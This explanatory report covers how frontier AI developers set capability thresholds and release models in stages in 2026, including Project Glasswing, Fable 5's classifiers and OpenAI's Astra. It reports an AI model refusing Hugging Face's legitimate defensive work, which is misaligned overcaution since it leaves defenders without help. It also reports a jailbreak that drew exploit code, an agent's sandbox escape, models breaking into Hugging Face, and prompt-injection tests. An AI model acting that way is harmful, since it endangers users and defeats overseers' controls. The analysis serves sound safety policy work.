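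Anthropic defines "double" as two years of progress in one. If computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This threshold is much higher than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic reworded the policy in April 2026 to make that clear.

Even with this definition, it is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. METR's November estimate of about a doubling would put Anthropic close to it, but other reasonable analyses of the same benchmark scores would put Anthropic far below or well above it.

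Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and the lower alert thresholds described earlier. In its 2025 versions, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before general release.

The companies make release decisions themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a group of internal safety leaders at OpenAI reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management decides. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewers, but the review cannot block a release.

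### What counts as evidence

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body that includes the leading developers, describes three kinds of test:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific skill that attackers lack. If the model can't supply it, the developer concludes that the obstacle remains.
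- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measures how much the model helps.

Each test is more expensive and more informative than the one before. The report suggests that benchmarks for a relative assessment should correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that the developer doesn't have to test every dangerous skill. Relying on such benchmarks carries a risk. For example, a relative assessment of Claude Mythos Preview based on coding scores would have shown that it was stronger than Opus 4.6 and needed more tests, but not how much better it was at exploiting flaws.

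For a model near a threshold, the release decision depends on whether the developer acts when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability or only once tests demonstrate it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's rule is to act at that point, before it has proof of danger. Under the opposite rule, a developer could release a model because a weak scaffold or a short test had failed to reveal the ability.

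A drawback of the rule is that ruling anything out becomes harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as if the model might have crossed it.

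Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now asks developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed one. This is honest about the state of testing and lets the company use evidence nobody anticipated, but it also makes the policy harder to enforce. An outsider can check whether a score exceeded 50%, but experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong, as Anthropic acknowledges in the policy.

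### How much margin is enough?

A margin has to cover two errors. Testers may not have brought out everything today's model can do, and the next model may improve more than expected before its own tests. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds mainly address the second error, while OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule is more useful for the first.

Under Anthropic's original policy, tests were supposed to leave a buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had used rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as making several attempts and picking the best. The company judged the added risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the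 time, but it thought it might need numerical predictions in future.

The second series of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no such number. It allowed a release under the existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The distance needed depends on how wrong the tests and forecasts usually are. For example, a better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. If the same could happen on a test of a dangerous capability, a developer that considered 60% too high would have to treat a score of a little over 30% as a warning.

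A safety margin gives warning only if the score rises gradually. Opus 4.6's results would have warned Anthropic that Mythos Preview could exploit Firefox only if the alarm had been set at a success rate below 1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. For abilities that appear this suddenly, a margin on the final score is of little use. The developer would do better to set the alarm on the separate steps of an attack, or to run the full set of tests on every new model.

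The EU asks developers to put more of this in writing through its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also lists forecasts of wider trends, such as those in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, as information developers can use to assess risks.

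Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the code, they should consider improvements after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to elicit, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The last of these is the most useful for forecasting because it gives developers a reason to track how accurate their forecasts are. A company whose forecasts had missed by 23 points, as the public forecast for Cybench did, would have to explain why a margin of 10 points was enough. However, developers choose the size of the margin themselves.

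### When does caution pay?

Safety engineers often aim for a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British law that Khlaaf and colleagues recommend for choosing controls. It means weighing what a precaution achieves against what it costs. For a limited release, the comparison is

$$p\times L\times a>d$$

where p is the chance of a serious loss under a full release, L is the size of that loss, a is the share of it that a limited release would avoid, and d is the cost of the delay. Caution pays when the left side is larger.

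In an invented example, the loss would be 100, a limited release would avoid 80% of it, and the delay would lose 2. If the chance of the loss is 5%, the limited release avoids a loss of 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 on average, so it is worth the delay. If the chance is 2%, it avoids only 1.6, and the developer should release the model to everybody. The break-even chance is 2.5%.

Forecasters can rarely tell a 2% risk from a 5% risk, but the developer can still decide by averaging the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 8%. The average is 3.1%, so the limited release saves about 2.5 and is worthwhile. A developer who used only the most likely value, 1%, would make the wrong choice. An uncertain forecast can justify more caution than a confident one with the same most likely value, because it includes some chance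 that the risk is much higher.

The same example shows what a better forecast is worth. Without more information, the best choice is the limited release, which has an expected cost of 2.62: 2 for the delay and 0.62 for the losses it fails to avoid. If a test could reveal the true risk first, the developer would choose full release in the 1% case, with an expected cost of 1, and limited release in the 8% case, with an expected cost of 3.6. The overall expected cost would fall by 0.84 to 1.78, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 0.84 for the test, more than a third of the cost of the delay.

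All of these inputs are hard to measure. The share avoided, a, depends on what other companies do. If a rival releases a similar model during the delay, attackers can use that one, and a might fall from 80% to 30%. At a 5% risk, the limited release would then save only 1.5, which is less than the loss from the delay. Averages are also a poor guide when the loss would be irreversible, because good outcomes elsewhere can't make up for it. A developer also can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, so it can't use what it learns later to change that decision.

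### Who pays for a delay, and who pays for a mistake

The calculation above adds up everyone's losses, but the company making the decision bears only some of them. It loses sales during a delay and may fall behind its competitors. If someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have used the model.

Suppose the company would bear a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. At a 5% risk, the limited release saves society 4 but saves the company only 0.4, while the company bears most of the 2 lost to the delay. Acting only in its own interest, the company would release the model fully unless the risk was above 25%. Laws that make developers liable for more of the harm would narrow the gap between the company's interest and society's. Giving the decision to someone outside the company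 would also narrow it, though that person would have to rely heavily on the company's own tests.

Delays also harm outsiders. A company that defends its software with AI has to wait for the stronger model, and a limited release usually reaches large, well-known organisations first. Khlaaf and colleagues listed unequal access as a hazard because people and businesses in excluded countries would miss out on the productivity gains. They also considered how harm was distributed, since a moderate average can hide serious harm to one group.

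Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release out of caution loses ground to those that keep going. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits to the stricter recommendations only if it is confident that its competitors are following them too.

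Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That is plausible, and the falling value of *a* in the example above shows the same effect. But every company can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. When Anthropic changed its policy, it said the situation described in its argument had not yet arisen.

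According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". The company used this experience to argue for limits that would apply to all leading developers at once.

### A limit based on loss

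A shared limit needs a measure that every company can use. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which comes directly from the loss:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so perplexity can warn of abilities that no one has thought to test. He expected further transformative abilities once the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. To act on such a forecast, developers would agree not to cross a perplexity limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

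*People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published on 30 November, turned this into a broader proposal. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could raise them as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

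Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

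OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit based on loss would have treated them as equally capable. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as their size suggests, the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the usual pace.

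Limits based on training compute have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* noted that the compute used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training continues to give more ability for the same compute, a model could have the abilities a legal compute threshold was meant to catch and still fall below it.

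Comparing companies is also difficult because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,050. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first model's loss per token is 0.84, while the second's is 0.70 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem if everyone used the same test text.

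Gaming a perplexity limit is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would never fall to the limit. An auditor would easily notice that trick but could miss subtler ones. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could make the measure unclear even if nobody meant to cheat.

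Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also worry that, while companies waited, they could keep inventing better training methods without using them in large pretraining runs. Progress would then jump if the limit was lifted or someone broke it. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think a flawed limit would slow progress and could improve over time.

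Loss has also become less predictable over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one. A developer that knows the compute and training recipe can predict its next model's loss well, but an outsider extending the trend in 2025 would have been far off.

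A loss limit is therefore measurable before anyone knows what a model can do, but it doesn't directly measure anything dangerous. Hacking success and AI's contribution to research are closer to the danger but much harder to forecast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements would help the public better judge how close a company is to losing control of its research. But they depend on internal records, so outsiders would need the access that Anthropic says it plans to give to independent evaluators.

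A developer could use a model's loss to decide when to test it, then use the test results to decide what to release. When the loss fell below an agreed value, the developer would run its full set of exploit and research tests before continuing. This threshold would have missed o3, so the developer would also need a trigger for reinforcement learning, such as a doubling of the compute used for it since the last full round of tests.

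## How have code models been released in stages, and did it help?

Staged release gave some defenders a useful head start in 2026, but defenders have yet to fix most of the flaws that models found during it. Large companies repaired a lot of their own software within weeks. By early November, open-source projects had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### What a stage can hold back

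A developer with a worrying test result can restrict a model's release instead of withholding it entirely. It can limit access to certain users, such as companies that run critical software. It can offer the model to everybody but switch off some features, such as writing exploits. It can cap usage, which matters for hacking because a model that rarely succeeds needs many attempts. It can also set the safeguards to block anything doubtful at first and loosen them later.

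All of these limits work because the model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can quickly tighten them again. Once the developer publishes the weights (the model's parameters), nobody can recall the copies.

OpenAI's first staged release, in 2019, was of the weights of GPT-2, a model that wrote ordinary text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It couldn't take back weights it had published, but it could have withheld the larger versions if a smaller one had caused trouble. Researchers used the nine months to test how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. But in August two graduate students published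 their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, so for the last two and a half months anyone could already download a model similar to the one OpenAI was holding back.

GitHub kept Copilot's weights private and limited access through a preview with a waiting list, which ran from June 2021 to June 2022 and included more than 1.2 million developers. In files where they had Copilot switched on, it wrote nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, so GitHub learned that people found it useful. Researchers at New York University used the preview to test Copilot on tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had a flaw. GitHub could not have learned this from its usage figures, because programmers accept flawed code that looks fine.

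### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, to about 50 organisations so that they could search their own software for flaws. Nobody else could use the model, even for work unrelated to security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that access was restricted because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

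On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic justified the expansion with evidence that the programme worked. The original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

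Public release required a different kind of evidence about safeguards. In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, saying the safeguards were robust enough.

Anthropic can't have built them in seven days. It had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the June announcement may have been cautious or slightly out of date. But outsiders had only the announcements, in which the condition for the next stage went from unmet to met within a week. The step from 50 partners to the general public took 63 days.

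### Fable 5, with some requests going to a weaker model

The Glasswing partners, about 200 firms by June, according to Fortune (2026), could use Mythos 5 without the safeguards on hacking. The public got the same model under the name Fable 5, with smaller AI systems called classifiers monitoring each conversation. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, and said that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

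The evidence for the release came from people trying to get past the classifiers. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole range of harmful requests. Another partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

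Like the 20 failed attempts in the earlier example, a thousand hours without a success still leaves room for a small success rate. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none is 5% when

$$e^{-1000\lambda}=0.05,\qquad \lambda\approx 0.003$$

At that rate a jailbreak takes about 333 hours to find, and 10,000 people trying for an hour each would find about 30. Most users are less skilled than the testers, which lowers this number, but some attackers are more patient.

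A narrower trick surfaced within three days. Researchers at Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing power, got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls, which are rules against passing sensitive technology to foreigners, to both models on 12 June. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

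Anthropic then gave the same problem to other models, and every one it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that result is right, the trick got around the classifiers but gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the trick in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

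The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic had vetted its users. The evidence behind the full return was the new classifier, which government testers had tried. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

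### GPT-5.6 Sol, limited at the government's request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had planned a broad release, but the government asked it to start with a small group. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named.

By OpenAI's own tests, GPT‑5.6 Sol did not need special release restrictions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places the model below the company's Critical threshold because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and parts of exploits but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

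OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Twenty hand-picked customers are too few to show much about either. OpenAI didn't name a test result that would end the preview. It said only that it expected a broader release in the coming weeks, which came in July.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

In August, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. For hacking, OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a broad goal.

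Astra's release slipped by several weeks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused everything after other models it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and then took extra time for safety work. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to be rated Critical.

OpenAI released the model anyway two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work got it first, followed by paying ChatGPT customers and developers. WBAP's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) shows that the model was reaching ChatGPT by 8 September. Five days is too short to learn much from the first group, so the limit on features mattered more. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with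 hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. Only a small group of testers, including the US government, got the model's full hacking ability.

One piece of evidence supporting the release was that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of cyber misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each rewording of a refused request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a user would have about even odds of getting at least one through in eight tries. OpenAI relied on further protections to catch such users, including monitoring that can stop a task.

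Those layers also stop people who are doing nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms could interrupt even work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user can review the flagged action, but if a developer's own software is calling the model directly, the task stops. An agent could lose several hours of work this way.

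Hale (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 would probably be released late.

### GPT-6 Cyber, for approved customers

In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red also allows simulated attacks. On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and said that the other Red customers would get it within weeks.

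OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work than its public models and to refuse fewer security requests. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with Sol. These results are a good reason to restrict the model, but they don't show when it would be safe to give more people access.

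By then the leading companies had settled on similar arrangements, with one version for the public and another for vetted users. In April, restricted access had been a delay before general release, but the division had since become permanent. Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos when it upgraded both in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes. Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

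### The government's part

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. The order called participation voluntary, and officials were still working out the details when they used export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

After that, voluntary requests were harder to refuse. OpenAI agreed to the request for government approval of customers, although it said it did not want this to become the long-term default. It had good reason to agree, because it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

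The 12 June action had serious problems as a way of managing risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The US government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so early access had not prevented the surprise. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using Fable 5 but did not bar American criminals, who could use it until Anthropic shut it down for everyone.

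Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings and saw no risk beyond those other public models also pose. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a model. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but Stamos's view supports its position.

Still, the government had to act before anyone had finished the analysis. Reviewing the evidence with Anthropic and Amazon took about two weeks, and if the trick had turned out to be universal, open access during that time could have done a lot of damage. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

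Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

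An approval law would replace private talks, which were Trahan's main complaint about the June decisions, with published rules. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI went from Sol, which it rated below Critical, to Astra, which it rated Critical, in about ten weeks. So a regulator would have to write rules for models whose abilities nobody can yet forecast.

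### Releasing the weights

A downloaded model comes without the classifiers, usage caps and customer checks described above. Its only safeguards are those in the weights, and a sufficiently skilled user can try to train them away.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce the model's hacking ability, and released it on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the 57.5-point increase that would otherwise have occurred.

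This is to be expected if hacking ability comes largely from general coding skill. Without the textbook examples, the model can still read code, spot mistakes and try things until they work. Users can also restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model on it, though they would need the data and some computing power.

Moonshot held the weights back for 12 days and published them on 4 November. During such a delay, the company can watch how people use the hosted model and cancel the release of the weights if something goes wrong. But 12 days gives defenders little time. Anthropic found that serious flaws discovered by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, even after the report reaches the right person.

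Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face was responding to the July break-in, Anthropic's models refused to help because the work looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. A small software project can use such a model without asking for permission.

That benefit has to be weighed against the fact that the developer can't recall published weights. If a test misses something in a hosted model, the developer faces an embarrassing few weeks of tightening restrictions. Before publishing weights, the developer should assume that somebody will tune the model for attacks and give it the best available scaffold, and should test it under those conditions.

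### How many flaws did the head start fix?

The best public data come from Anthropic's own search of open-source software for flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. Both count flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
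| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, because Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day and maintainers were patching about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new flaws were reported.

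The true patch rate is probably somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them will be false alarms that need no patch. Some real flaws are also too minor to be worth fixing.

The backlog starts before maintainers receive any reports. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through this review process, which it attributes to limited capacity. Models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws altogether, so finding them was no longer the slow part.

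In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questioned the quality of the findings as well as the pace. Almost five months into the project, Anthropic's ledger of individual findings showed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger showed as fixed. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on security flaws, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger.

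The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he found something fishy about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding them, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It instead publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets people confirm later that the finding existed and that Anthropic did not alter the details, but doesn't show whether the finding was important.

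Glasswing's partners did much better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies have paid staff who know the code and can release a fix without waiting for anyone else.

For patching flaws, staff seem to matter more than access to the strongest model. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which anybody could buy. That is more than three times what open-source projects had patched by November with reports from Mythos Preview and other models. The businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the businesses were also working on their own code, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down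 its reports. Without more help, a longer head start would mostly have added to their backlog of unpatched flaws.

The head start was also short compared with how long a repair takes. A typical serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, and the industry usually waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. That adds up to 59 days, and Fable 5 came out 63 days after Glasswing began. Maintainers therefore had to learn of a typical serious flaw within the first four days for users to have the usual time to install the patch before Fable 5's release. Fable 5's classifiers effectively extended the head start, because the public still couldn't use the model's full hacking ability.

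### Rivals, outsiders and the guest list

A head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model somewhere else. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to 12 months. But OpenAI announced Sol just 80 days after Glasswing began, and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens.

This was only one benchmark, and OpenAI also put safeguards on its model, so attackers did not gain unrestricted access in June. The length of defenders' head start depends on the least careful developer with a capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after Glasswing began, but its score on a single hacking test doesn't show whether it can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview could. The head start lasted seven months if it can; otherwise, defenders still have some time left.

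Most defenders never got into Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June, at most 0.2% of that number. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating the terms of its access then. Prioritising widely used software was a sensible way to allocate the few places, because fixing it also protects users outside Glasswing, but those fixes don't protect a small company's own website or a hospital's custom software.

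Someone also has to choose who gets access, and that access is worth money. A security firm with GPT-6 Cyber can offer its clients a service that firms without it can't, and OpenAI counts sales of such tools among its main sources of growth. Anthropic has named some of Glasswing's members and described how it chose them. OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full abilities, so a firm that it turned away can't tell whether it failed a security check or was rejected for being too small.

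## What can monitoring during a limited release detect?

Monitoring during a limited release can detect faults that occur at least once in every few thousand sessions, and it can put an upper limit on how often rarer ones occur. A fault that never appeared in the trial could still occur every day after full release, because a popular product runs far more sessions in a day than the whole trial did. The upper limit also applies only if the public uses the model much as the trial's users did.

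### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent to a small group and records n sessions, none of which contains a harmful event such as deleting a customer's data. If each session independently has a chance p of such an event, the calculation used earlier for 20 failed attempts gives the highest rate that still fits the clean record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

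The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

After 10,000 sessions without a harmful event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 0.03%. At ten million sessions a day, that would mean 3,000 harmful events a day. To bring this upper limit down to one event a day, the developer would need 30 million sessions without a harmful event, which is three days of public use.

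The true rate may be far below the limit, but a developer that releases after every clean trial will sometimes release a faulty model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, calculates the odds of passing a 100-run exam that allows no safety failures. A skill with a true failure rate of 1% passes 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes 5% of the time. One of the seven skills that passed had a safety failure when the researchers reused it.

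The sessions also have to be independent. If 50 customers each run 200 nearly identical sessions, the 10,000 sessions amount to closer to 50 independent observations, and the limit rises from 0.03% towards 6%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of auto mode, which uses a classifier to approve or block the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. An outside firm tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, so if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, 3/72, or about 4%, is a safer limit.

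### Events that the monitor misses

If a monitor catches only a share s of harmful events, a session produces a detected event with probability ps. A clean record then shows only that ps is below 3/n, so

$$p<\frac{3}{n\,s}$$

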